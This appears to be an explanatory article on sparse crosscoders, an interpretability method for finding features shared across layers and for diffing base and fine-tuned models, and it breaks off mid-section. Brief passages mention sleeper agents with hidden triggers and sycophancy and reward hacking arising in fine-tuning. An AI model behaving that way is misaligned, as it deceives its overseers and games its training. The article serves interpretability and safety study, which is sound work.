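# Sparse crosscoders: Anthropic's 2024 method for finding features shared across layers and models

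## What a crosscoder is and how it is trained

A sparse crosscoder is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts that a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from the computations inside it. Similar older tools are each used on one place in one model, while a crosscoder covers several layers or several models at once and describes them all with a single list of features. Ideally, each feature matches one concept.

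Six Anthropic researchers (Jack Lindsey, Adly Templeton, Jonathan Marcus, Thomas Conerly, Joshua Batson and Christopher Olah) introduced sparse crosscoders on 25 October 2024 in a preliminary research note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They described it as less rigorous than the team's finished papers and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. Later papers still use the note's definitions, but its experiments need more caution, and the researchers describe their comparison of different models as very preliminary.

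### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running sum, a vector called the residual stream. The residual stream after layer 10 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs in the first ten layers have added.

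Reading concepts from single coordinates of such a vector mostly fails, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but it can hold a great many more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at a time, the interference between them stays small. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons with several meanings can also arise for other reasons.

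A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap at one layer. Its encoder turns the activation $a$ into a much longer list of feature activities $f_1, f_2, \dots$, most of them zero for any given token. Its decoder stores one vector per feature and rebuilds the activation by adding these vectors up, each multiplied by its feature's activity. The stored vectors together form the dictionary. In the version Anthropic uses, training minimises

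$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert ,$$

where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt activation and $W_{dec,i}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$. On the left is the squared error of the reconstruction. On the right is the L1 penalty, which keeps activity low, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

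The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by its decoder norm, $\lVert W_{dec,i}\rVert$, which is the length of its decoder vector. Without this factor, training could halve every activity and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or switching off any features. Barez and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to fix every decoder vector at length 1. Multiplying activity by length also works, and it lets the lengths vary. A crosscoder needs this because the lengths show where a feature is at work.

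A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a computation, whereas an SAE's features describe a state. Lindsey and colleagues treat both SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder.

### Why read several layers together

One motive for crosscoders comes from the additive structure of the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the stream, one can redraw two neighbouring layers as nearly parallel branches, with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later. If computing a feature takes a single step and the model has layers to spare, that step can be split between layers. Layer 7 might do part of the work and layer 8 the rest, so that the complete feature exists only in the sum of their contributions. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition.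 An SAE trained on the output of layer 7 alone would find only a fragment of the feature. Researchers already address a similar problem in networks designed with parallel branches by training one dictionary across the branches.

The argument makes cross-layer superposition plausible but does not establish that it happens. The second motive does not depend on this hypothesis. It concerns features that stay in the residual stream after a layer adds them, which separate SAEs find again at every layer. In the note's hypothetical example, features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, say by a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. SAEs at each of the five layers find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, for a total of 13 features. Most of the arrows in the resulting causal graph only connect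 a feature to itself at the next layer. An ideal crosscoder finds three features, and its causal graph shows only 1 and 2 leading to 3.

In a deep model, a crosscoder could make it much quicker to trace a feature to its origin. If a feature in layer 10 depends on something computed in layer 1, an analyst with per-layer SAEs has to trace the influence through every layer in between. With a crosscoder whose layer-1 feature also writes to layer 10, the analyst can go straight back to layer 1. Anthropic's researchers warn that this shorter causal account probably differs from the one that holds in the underlying model. Any of the layers in between may have altered the feature on the way.

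### The encoder, the decoders and the loss

A crosscoder begins with the activations $a^l(x)$ of one token $x$ at every layer $l$ in a chosen set. Each layer has its own encoder matrix $W^l_{enc}$, and the encoder adds up what all of these matrices produce:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^l_{enc}\,a^l(x)+b_{enc}\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The crosscoder adds the layers' contributions before applying ReLU, so it can pick up features that two layers compute jointly. For example, signals in layers 7 and 8 may each be too weak to switch a feature on, but strong enough when added together. The result is one list of feature activities for the token, shared by all layers.

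Reconstruction goes the other way, and here each layer has its own decoder:

$$\hat a^l(x)=W^l_{dec}\,f(x)+b^l_{dec}.$$

A feature thus has a single activation on each token but a separate decoder vector for each layer. These vectors can differ in direction. They can also differ in length, so a feature may be strong in the middle of the network and absent at both ends. It counts as one feature because it is active on the same tokens across layers.

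The loss adds the squared errors of all the layers and then penalises activity. As printed in the 2024 note, the formula has no coefficient in front of the penalty, although the experiments in the note did use a fixed one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an Anthropic follow-up from February 2025, include it. In the notation above, their loss for one token is

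$$\sum_{l}\lVert a^l(x)-\hat a^l(x)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_{l}\lVert W^l_{dec,i}\rVert ,$$

and training minimises its average over a large body of text. A feature with activity 3 and decoder norms of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 in three layers adds 3 × 1.7 = 5.1, times $\lambda$, to the penalty. It earns its place only if it lowers the squared errors by more than that.

Activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, and the larger ones would dominate the squared error. In their experiment on a whole model, Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalised each layer's activations separately before training, so that every layer counted about equally.

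### From layers to models

The activations in these equations can come from different models as well as different layers, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write the equations with an index $m$ that can stand for either. When $m$ stands for a model, the method can be used for model diffing, the search for internal differences between two models. The usual pair is a model before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a general text predictor into, for example, a chat assistant. Fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope that the internal changes are few and easier to study than the whole model.

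Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write out the case of a base model and its chat version. Both models process the same text. The encoder takes the activations from a given layer in each and computes one shared activity $f_j(x)$ for every feature $j$. The reconstructions are then

$$\hat h^{base}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{base}+b^{base},\qquad \hat h^{chat}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{chat}+b^{chat},$$

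with a separate decoder vector, $d_j^{base}$ or $d_j^{chat}$, for each model. If a concept matters in both models, both vectors need some length. If it matters only in the chat model, the base model's reconstruction has no use for the feature and $d_j^{base}$ should shrink towards zero.

The relative decoder norm expresses this as one model's share of the feature's total decoder norm. If the norm is 1 in both models, the share is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the norm is 0 in one model and 1 in the other, the share is 0 or 1, depending on which model's share is measured, and the feature is model-exclusive. This interpretation assumes that a model lacks the concept when its norm is near zero, and much of the later dispute about crosscoders is about whether that assumption holds.

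A crosscoder can be trained on more than two models, and the models need not be closely related. If they differ a lot, however, it is unclear which of their layers correspond. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder could then cover several layers of each model.

### Why the penalty adds the norms

Laying the activations of two models end to end, as one long vector, and training an ordinary SAE on it would give almost the same thing as a crosscoder. The encoder and decoder equations would be identical. The difference is in the penalty. An ordinary SAE would use the length of the whole long decoder vector, which is the square root of the summed squares of the two norms. The crosscoder uses the plain sum of the two norms. For activity 1 and $\lambda=1$ the costs come out as follows:

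| What the dictionary contains | Sum of norms | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature, norm 1 in each model | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two exclusive features, norm 1 in one model each | 2 | 2 |
| One feature, norm 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other | 1.1 | 1.005 |

With the square-root penalty, merging two exclusive features into a shared one reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41 whenever both are active. This favors merging features even where the two models have little in common. With the sum penalty, the total is 2 either way, so whether the features merge depends on how well each option reconstructs the activations.

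The bottom row shows a stronger effect. If a feature belongs to one model, giving it a short vector of length 0.1 in the other adds only 0.005 to the penalty under the root. Under the sum, it adds the full 0.1, so a vector that contributes little will shrink to zero. This is consistent with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' report that adding the norms model by model encourages exclusive features, while taking one norm over both models does not produce them. But Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can also make a concept look exclusive to one model when both have it.

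Lindsey and colleagues also used the sum to make a crosscoder's loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. If a concept is present with norm 1 in all 18 layers of a model, 18 SAEs would each have a feature for it, for a total penalty of 18. A single crosscoder feature would also have a penalty of 18 under the sum, but only 4.24 under the root. With the root, the crosscoder would therefore have a lower loss even if it had found nothing that the SAEs missed.

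All the experiments in the 2024 note use the sum. The root gives a better trade-off between squared error and the number of active features across all layers together, and the note suggests it may be preferable when neither comparison with SAEs nor finding layer-specific or model-specific features matters.

Even the sum favours shared features over exclusive ones when places in the dictionary are scarce, as they are for any large model. A shared feature takes up one place instead of the two that a pair of exclusive features would need. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is double.

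### Acausal, weakly causal and strictly causal crosscoders

In the basic design, every feature reads from all the layers and helps reconstruct all of them. Lindsey and colleagues call this an acausal crosscoder because it ignores the order in which the model computes. For example, the activity of a feature that writes to layer 2 may depend on layer 15, which the model computes later. This does no harm when cataloguing a model's features, but it is awkward for explaining how one feature causes another, since a cause should not come after its effect. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies the acausal design to a small story-writing model, using a single set of features for 17 points before and after its attention modules and MLPs.

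A weakly causal crosscoder takes the order of the layers into account. In the version the 2024 note focuses on, each feature reads from only one layer, its encoder layer $i$, and its decoders reconstruct layer $i$ and every layer after it. This arrangement lets an analyst go directly from layer 10 back to layer 1.

In the note's strictly causal version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature also reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it helps predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. No feature has to reproduce its own input, so the dictionary describes only what the MLPs add. Five months after the note, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) made the cross-layer transcoder the basis of Anthropic's method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. Its penalty uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which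 equals the square root of the sum of their squared lengths, an option the 2024 note did not adopt. Barez and colleagues count $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices in a full set of cross-layer transcoders for $L$ layers, or 171 for 18 layers, compared with 18 for an acausal crosscoder.

Strictly causal crosscoders of this kind cannot capture what attention layers compute, because each feature reads from and predicts outputs at the same token position, while attention moves information between positions. Lindsey and colleagues listed several ways around this, including using a weakly causal crosscoder for the attention outputs and a strictly causal one for the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues used the simplest option on the list. They record the attention pattern the model produces on a given prompt and hold it fixed, which makes the attention step linear. Their graphs can show which information moved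 from one token to another, but not why the model produced the attention pattern that moved it.

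## Features that span several layers

Crosscoders match features across layers by the tokens on which they are active. Each feature has one activation per token, shared by all the layers, but its direction can differ from layer to layer. Earlier work matched features by direction. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations from all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model. Every activation had to be a sparse sum of the same dictionary vectors, so a feature keeps one direction throughout the model, while its activity on a given token can change from layer to layer.

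Each definition covers cases that the other misses. One of the BERT features responds to the word "left". At layer 0 its strongest examples mix several senses of the word, at layer 2 most of them mean "departed", and by layer 4 all of them do. There, this feature alone separates the verb from other uses about as well as a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. A crosscoder gives each feature only one activity per token for all layers, so it could not show this gradual sharpening in a single feature. It would need at least two features, one for the word and one for the verb. But the method of Yun and colleagues cannot follow a concept if a later layer represents it in a new direction, which was common in the model that Anthropic studied.

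### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model. For comparison, they trained a separate SAE on each layer, with the same penalty coefficient. At each compute budget they tried different dictionary sizes and training lengths and kept the best combination.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. This is probably because the SAEs relearn persistent features at every layer, which leaves less room for other features.

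Each crosscoder feature takes more computation to train than an SAE feature, however, because it has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer. A crosscoder with 1,000 features takes as much computation as 18 SAEs with 1,000 features each, or 18,000 in total. The crosscoder therefore saves computation only if it needs far fewer features than the SAEs. In this experiment the reduction was too small, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs.

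The loss penalizes a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so it measures how concisely the dictionary describes single layers. To see how concisely it describes the whole model, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared the squared error with the number of active features, adding up the active features of all 18 SAEs. The crosscoder did far better by this measure. Part of its advantage comes from the counting method, since a concept that every SAE represents well is counted 18 times. A harder test for the crosscoder would first merge SAE features that are active on the same text, as a crosscoder does during training. The researchers thought this possible in theory but difficult in practice, partly because SAE training is random, and they did not report such a test.

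### Peaks, fading and drift

The same crosscoder gave a first look at how features develop across a model's layers. In a random sample of 50 features, most had their largest decoder norm at one layer and smaller norms in the layers before and after it. Some vanished abruptly, but the decline was often gradual, and many features kept a substantial norm across most or all of the layers. Yun and colleagues had found similarly smooth curves in BERT by averaging each feature's strongest activations at each layer.

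A typical feature's decoder vectors at different layers resembled each other much more than chance would predict, but their direction drifted substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Some features kept the same direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

Barez and colleagues describe the shortcut from a feature back to its origin as a jump over "identity operations", but when a feature drifts, the layers in between do more than pass it along unchanged.

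In a smaller experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. The encoder read only from the stream before the MLP, while the decoders reconstructed both. The features fell into three clear clusters by relative decoder norm: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those shared by both. The output-only features are those the MLP newly computes, and this encoder design lets an analyst trace which earlier features feed them. One output-only feature was active on words for uniqueness such as "special" and "exceptional", and its inputs were features for those individual words in particular contexts.

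The shared features' directions before the MLP and in its output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied widely. The MLP seems to pass on many features without changing their content, but writes them in a different direction. If this happens over many layers, a feature's direction would gradually drift.

A feature's norm would rise gradually if several layers computed it together, but also if one layer computed it and the next amplified it, so these results don't establish cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues said that telling these explanations apart would take more research, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved. They also didn't systematically check whether the features were interpretable, and reported only their impression that the features were about as interpretable as those from SAEs.

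### Limiting which layers a feature uses

If most features peak at one layer and fade, a crosscoder might save compute by giving each feature only a window of neighbouring layers. Lindsey and colleagues varied the window from one layer, which amounts to separate SAEs, to all 18. The loss improved at a fairly even rate as the window grew, so no narrow window captured most of the benefit. This fits the sampled norms, which show no typical width for a feature. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute.

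The researchers also tested weakly causal crosscoders, in which each feature reads from only one layer. For the same loss, these needed slightly more compute than separate SAEs and slightly less than acausal crosscoders, but they needed three to four times as many features as the acausal design. The compute figures come from a simple implementation that processes every feature on every token. Software that skips inactive features would greatly reduce the compute the decoders need, and the researchers thought it might allow weakly causal crosscoders to use less compute than SAEs.

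*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's larger-scale use of this design. The team released weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with each crosscoder covering four layers. To save compute, they skipped inactive features and built the starting dictionaries from trained single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs together produced many near-copies of the same concept from different layers, so they had to leave out features that resembled ones already chosen. These near-copies are independent evidence for the redundancy that Anthropic's researchers had inferred from the loss.

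### Reading from few layers, writing to many

Decoder norms show where a feature writes. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, examined where features read, and concluded that standard crosscoders largely fail to find cross-layer features. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight neighbouring middle layers of four small language models. For each feature they computed a score called coherence,

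$$c=\frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l},$$

where $s_l$ is the feature's strength at layer $l$. The score is 1 if all the strength is in one layer and 8 if it is equal in all eight. When $s_l$ is the decoder norm, the score is the norm coherence. For functional coherence, they replaced one layer's input with zeros and took $s_l$ to be the fraction by which the feature's activity changed. Suppose that blanking one layer changes the activity by 80%, blanking another changes it by 40%, and blanking any of the remaining six changes it by 5%. The functional coherence is then 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

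On Pythia-410M, one of the four models, the average norm coherence was above 7 and the average functional coherence was about 2. A typical feature wrote to all eight layers about equally but depended mostly on one or two of them.

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard design. Each layer has its own weights, with nothing to connect them, and nothing in training discourages a feature from relying on a single layer. Their redesigned crosscoder, the fmxcoder, changes both. It builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components (a low-rank tensor factorization), so each feature's behaviour across layers is made up of common patterns. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested a related approach for cross-layer transcoders, in which all features share linear maps between layers. In the full version of the fmxcoder, training also blanks each layer's input with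 a probability of 5%, but the fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that reads from only one layer is therefore useless whenever that layer's input is blanked.

Together, the two changes roughly doubled functional coherence and cut squared error by 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders. Demou and colleagues also tested how well single features could classify text. For each of six tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, they picked the feature that best separated the classes and scored it on new examples. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

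| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without blanking | fmxcoder with 5% blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Standard crosscoders did badly at classification on three of the four models, and the fmxcoders did better on all four. The fmxcoders scored best when trained without blanking layers, although their functional coherence on Pythia-410M was then only about 2. The better classification therefore comes from the shared components. Blanking raised coherence but lowered classification scores by 5 to 9 points. Some of the rise in coherence may occur because the measure blanks layers in the same way as the training.

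Blanking may still help in other ways. On Gemma2-2B, the most coherent features of the fmxcoder trained with blanking included one for US states and cities and one for negative emotions, while the least coherent were for digits, brackets and fragments of words. A language model judged 3,319 of this fmxcoder's features to be meaningful concepts, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. It did not judge the version without blanking, so it is unclear which of the two changes caused the difference. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge is not always reliable, and their main results come from one training run per model and variant.

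Their criticism weakens the 2024 results less than one might expect from the gap between 7 and 2. A feature can read from one layer and write to many, as every feature of a weakly causal crosscoder does by design. Such a feature has a functional coherence of exactly 1, however many layers it helps to reconstruct. Cross-layer superposition is also possible when functional coherence is low, because the residual stream accumulates each layer's output. If layers 7 and 8 each compute half of a feature, the stream after layer 8 contains both halves, and an encoder can read the whole feature there.

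The two experiments also differ in ways that could affect the norms. Lindsey and colleagues used an L1 penalty on decoder norms, and the norms of their features had peaks. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that does not constrain norms, and looked at eight adjacent layers, where nearly even norms are less surprising. Their work still shows that an even spread of norms is weak evidence that many layers contribute to a feature, and that a standard crosscoder can produce poor features even when nothing looks wrong with its norms.

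### From shared features to circuits

A dictionary used for circuit analysis should also have links between its features that match the model's own computation. For this purpose, Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

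Features that span several layers make explanations shorter. In one example, the model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what?" With a separate transcoder for each layer, the average path length from input to output was 3.7, and one path of length 7 consisted entirely of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into features at layer 1 and reduced the average path length to 2.3.

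In the graph from the separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other in a chain. The merging also removed this chain from the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model itself works this way, the simpler cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues had raised this worry in 2024 when discussing "literal vs isomorphic models". Moving from neurons to SAE features and then to crosscoder features frees the analyst from accidents of how a network lays out its computation, but each step leads further from the network itself. Adding error terms for everything the dictionary fails to reconstruct makes the simplified model isomorphic to the original, in the sense that it predicts exactly the same activations at every layer. The researchers saw downsides but thought the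 gain in interpretability would quite plausibly outweigh them.

Ameisen and colleagues later measured how reliable such a match is. They added error terms for a given prompt so that the two models agreed exactly, then disturbed both in the same way. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Separate transcoders for each layer did about equally well on this measure, so the cross-layer design is not the only cause of the discrepancies.

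Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, attributes the problem to the switch from modelling what activations represent to modelling how the network computes them. An SAE with understandable features and a small error validly describes the activations. A transcoder can meet the same standard but compute its outputs differently from the model, which may lead to different results on unfamiliar inputs. Olah demonstrates this with a small network that computes absolute values. When the training data repeated one input often enough, the transcoder learned a feature that memorised it, although the network had no special mechanism for that input.

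*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a failure tied to the cross-layer design. In a toy model that computes a logical function by known steps, a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs still match, but the transcoder no longer shows the path the model actually took. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used favors such shortcuts because it takes the square root of the sum of a feature's squared norms across layers. If an early feature already writes to one layer with norm 1, writing to another with norm 1 adds only 0.41 to the penalty, while a new feature at the later layer would add 1.

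Acausal crosscoders avoid this problem because they only describe states, but they leave the computation between states unexplained. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to measure this gap. It starts from the idea that someone who understands a model well should be able to prove that its loss is low with less work than running it on every input. The proof follows the crosscoder's reconstruction from layer to layer and bounds the error added at each step. Some of this error occurs because features interact inside MLP neurons. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each feature separately would give 3 and 0, for a total of 3.

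In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total size of all features' contributions. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token in the model's middle layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, while an ordinary one retained 10%.

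The method cannot yet prove anything useful about a whole model, because the error bounds become too loose once they extend beyond a single MLP layer. The interactions between features may be more useful, since grouping features by how strongly they interact produced clusters with related meanings. In early tests, the researchers also found significant interactions in sleeper agents, models trained to behave differently when a hidden trigger appears.

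## Features that appear in only one model

Programmers reviewing a change to a program usually read the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, rather than the whole program. Model diffing applies the same approach to neural networks. Developers who have already examined and deployed one model could check its successor by studying only what has changed inside it. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Olah that formulated the problem in 2018. They also credit Roger Grosse, who arrived at it independently in unpublished work, and Shah and colleagues, who compared models by finding changes to the data that affect how one model learns but not another. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which another researcher wrote after long exchanges with Olah, gives an early public description. It proposes using model diffing during training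 so that an overseer can follow how a model's concepts develop.

Older methods for comparing networks mostly gave one similarity score for two whole representations. A reviewer can't use such a score to identify which concepts differ. The score can also be misleading, because two models with the same features may score as different if they pack those features into overlapping directions in different ways.

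For safety work, the most useful comparison is between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, including sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted). In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a June 2025 post, members of Minder's team ask whether model diffing could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a sycophantic update. They add that base models probably show some of these behaviours too, and that fine-tuning may mainly change how often the behaviours appear and what triggers them.

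Reviewing only the changes saves work if there are few of them. SAEs trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned version, which is some evidence that there are few. But Minder and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes what a model already has. A crosscoder is also less reliable than a software diff, which is exact, because it estimates the differences and can get them wrong.

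### Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning

The estimate starts from the relative decoder norm. For a base model and a chat model, the chat model's share is

$$r_j=\frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert}.$$

The definition in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses the base model's share, which is $1-r_j$. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a share of exactly 0 or 1 almost never occurs in a standard crosscoder, so researchers must choose a cutoff. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if its share is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different scale, on which a feature counts as chat-only if its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm. That cutoff corresponds to a share of about 0.83, so their counts are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

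Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three obvious clusters: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up about 1% of the dictionary. This fits the hope that fine-tuning changes little, although a crosscoder with too few features to represent everything tends to learn shared ones anyway.

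Some exclusive features were immediately interpretable. Several base-only features represented human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave, including one for dialogues with a smartphone assistant. However, the researchers cherry-picked these examples and could not readily interpret most exclusive features. They had more success when they picked a token of interest and looked at the features active on it.

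Some shared features also differed between the models. For almost all shared features, the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which suggests that the concept plays the same role in both models. For a few thousand, the correlation between the vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further. A reviewer who read only the exclusive features would miss these shared ones, and there may be almost as many of them as there are features exclusive to either model.

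Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later examined smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. Shared features with poorly aligned vectors often responded to a specific context or a single token. The exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The researchers attribute both traits mainly to competition for dictionary space.

### Three model sizes at once

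Lindsey and colleagues also trained one acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Every feature had 30 decoder norms, one for each combination of model and layer. The researchers summarised these norms with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximates each feature's 30 norms as a sum of a few basic patterns.

With four patterns, one covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models. The researchers took this split as a sign that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. They had not yet looked at which features caused the split, so they did not know what the new representations encode. Like the Sonnet comparison, the experiment relies on decoder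 norms to show where a concept is present.

### An open replication

In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on models that anyone can download. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. Half of the training text came from a general collection and half from chat logs. On average, 81 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

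The same three clusters appeared, and most shared features again had closely aligned vectors, with a few clear exceptions. There were about 225 chat-specific features and about 60 base-specific ones, and Kissane and colleagues didn't know whether this imbalance came from the Gemma models or from their training setup. They looked at only a handful of these exclusive features and picked out the most interesting. One chat-specific feature seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant's answer. One base-specific feature seemed to be active as the answer began, and the researchers wondered whether fine-tuning had deleted an outdated representation of the assistant.

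A reader of the post suggested that a feature could also look base-only if fine-tuning leaves it permanently switched on in the chat model. The crosscoder can then absorb the feature into the chat model's bias, a constant vector that is added to every reconstruction and isn't penalized.

The replication confirmed that the clusters are easy to reproduce, but clusters alone do not show that a crosscoder has assigned each concept to the right cluster. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also obtained three clusters from synthetic data in which they knew which features were exclusive to one model.

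### Two ways to mistake a shared concept for an exclusive one

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a decoder norm near zero for the base model even when that model has the concept.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the feature's activity is fixed at 1, and the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.6. For a concept of strength $s$, training chooses the norm $n$ that minimises

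$$(s-n)^2+0.6\,n .$$

The minimum is at $n=s-0.3$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than 0.3. The chat norm is therefore 0.7 and the base norm is 0. The chat model's true share of the concept is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, but its share calculated from the crosscoder's norms is 1. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the chat model uses a concept on 90 tokens and the base model uses it on 70, with 60 tokens in common. An informative dictionary would have a shared feature for those 60 tokens, a chat-only feature for the chat model's other 30 and a base-only feature for the base model's other 10. But the crosscoder can instead use just two features, a chat-only one active on all 90 tokens and a base-only one active on all 70.

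Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. They also have the same penalty, which sums the norms, so one shared feature adds as much as two exclusive ones. The version with two features also leaves room in the dictionary for another feature. But the base model also uses the concept on two-thirds of the tokens where the "chat-only" feature is active.

Minder and colleagues found traces of decoupling in their 73,728-feature L1 crosscoder for the Gemma models. In 109 cases, the vector of a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction as that of a base-only feature. Some of these pairs were often active together, which suggests that the crosscoder had split a shared concept. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. The two models may well represent these concepts identically but use them differently, which would be a real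 effect of fine-tuning but not a new concept.

A similar effect may explain why the two models in Anthropic's comparisons consistently had almost the same number of exclusive features. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic data with fixed sets of shared and exclusive features, the counts followed the true proportions. They then gave both models the same pool of features but varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both models at once came out as exclusive, in equal numbers for the two models. The uneven Gemma counts suggest that the symmetry is not inherent to crosscoders. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's experiments that apparent differences between models can arise partly from dictionary training.

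### Latent Scaling

To find out how common these errors are, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's contribution to the chat model and looks for the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens:

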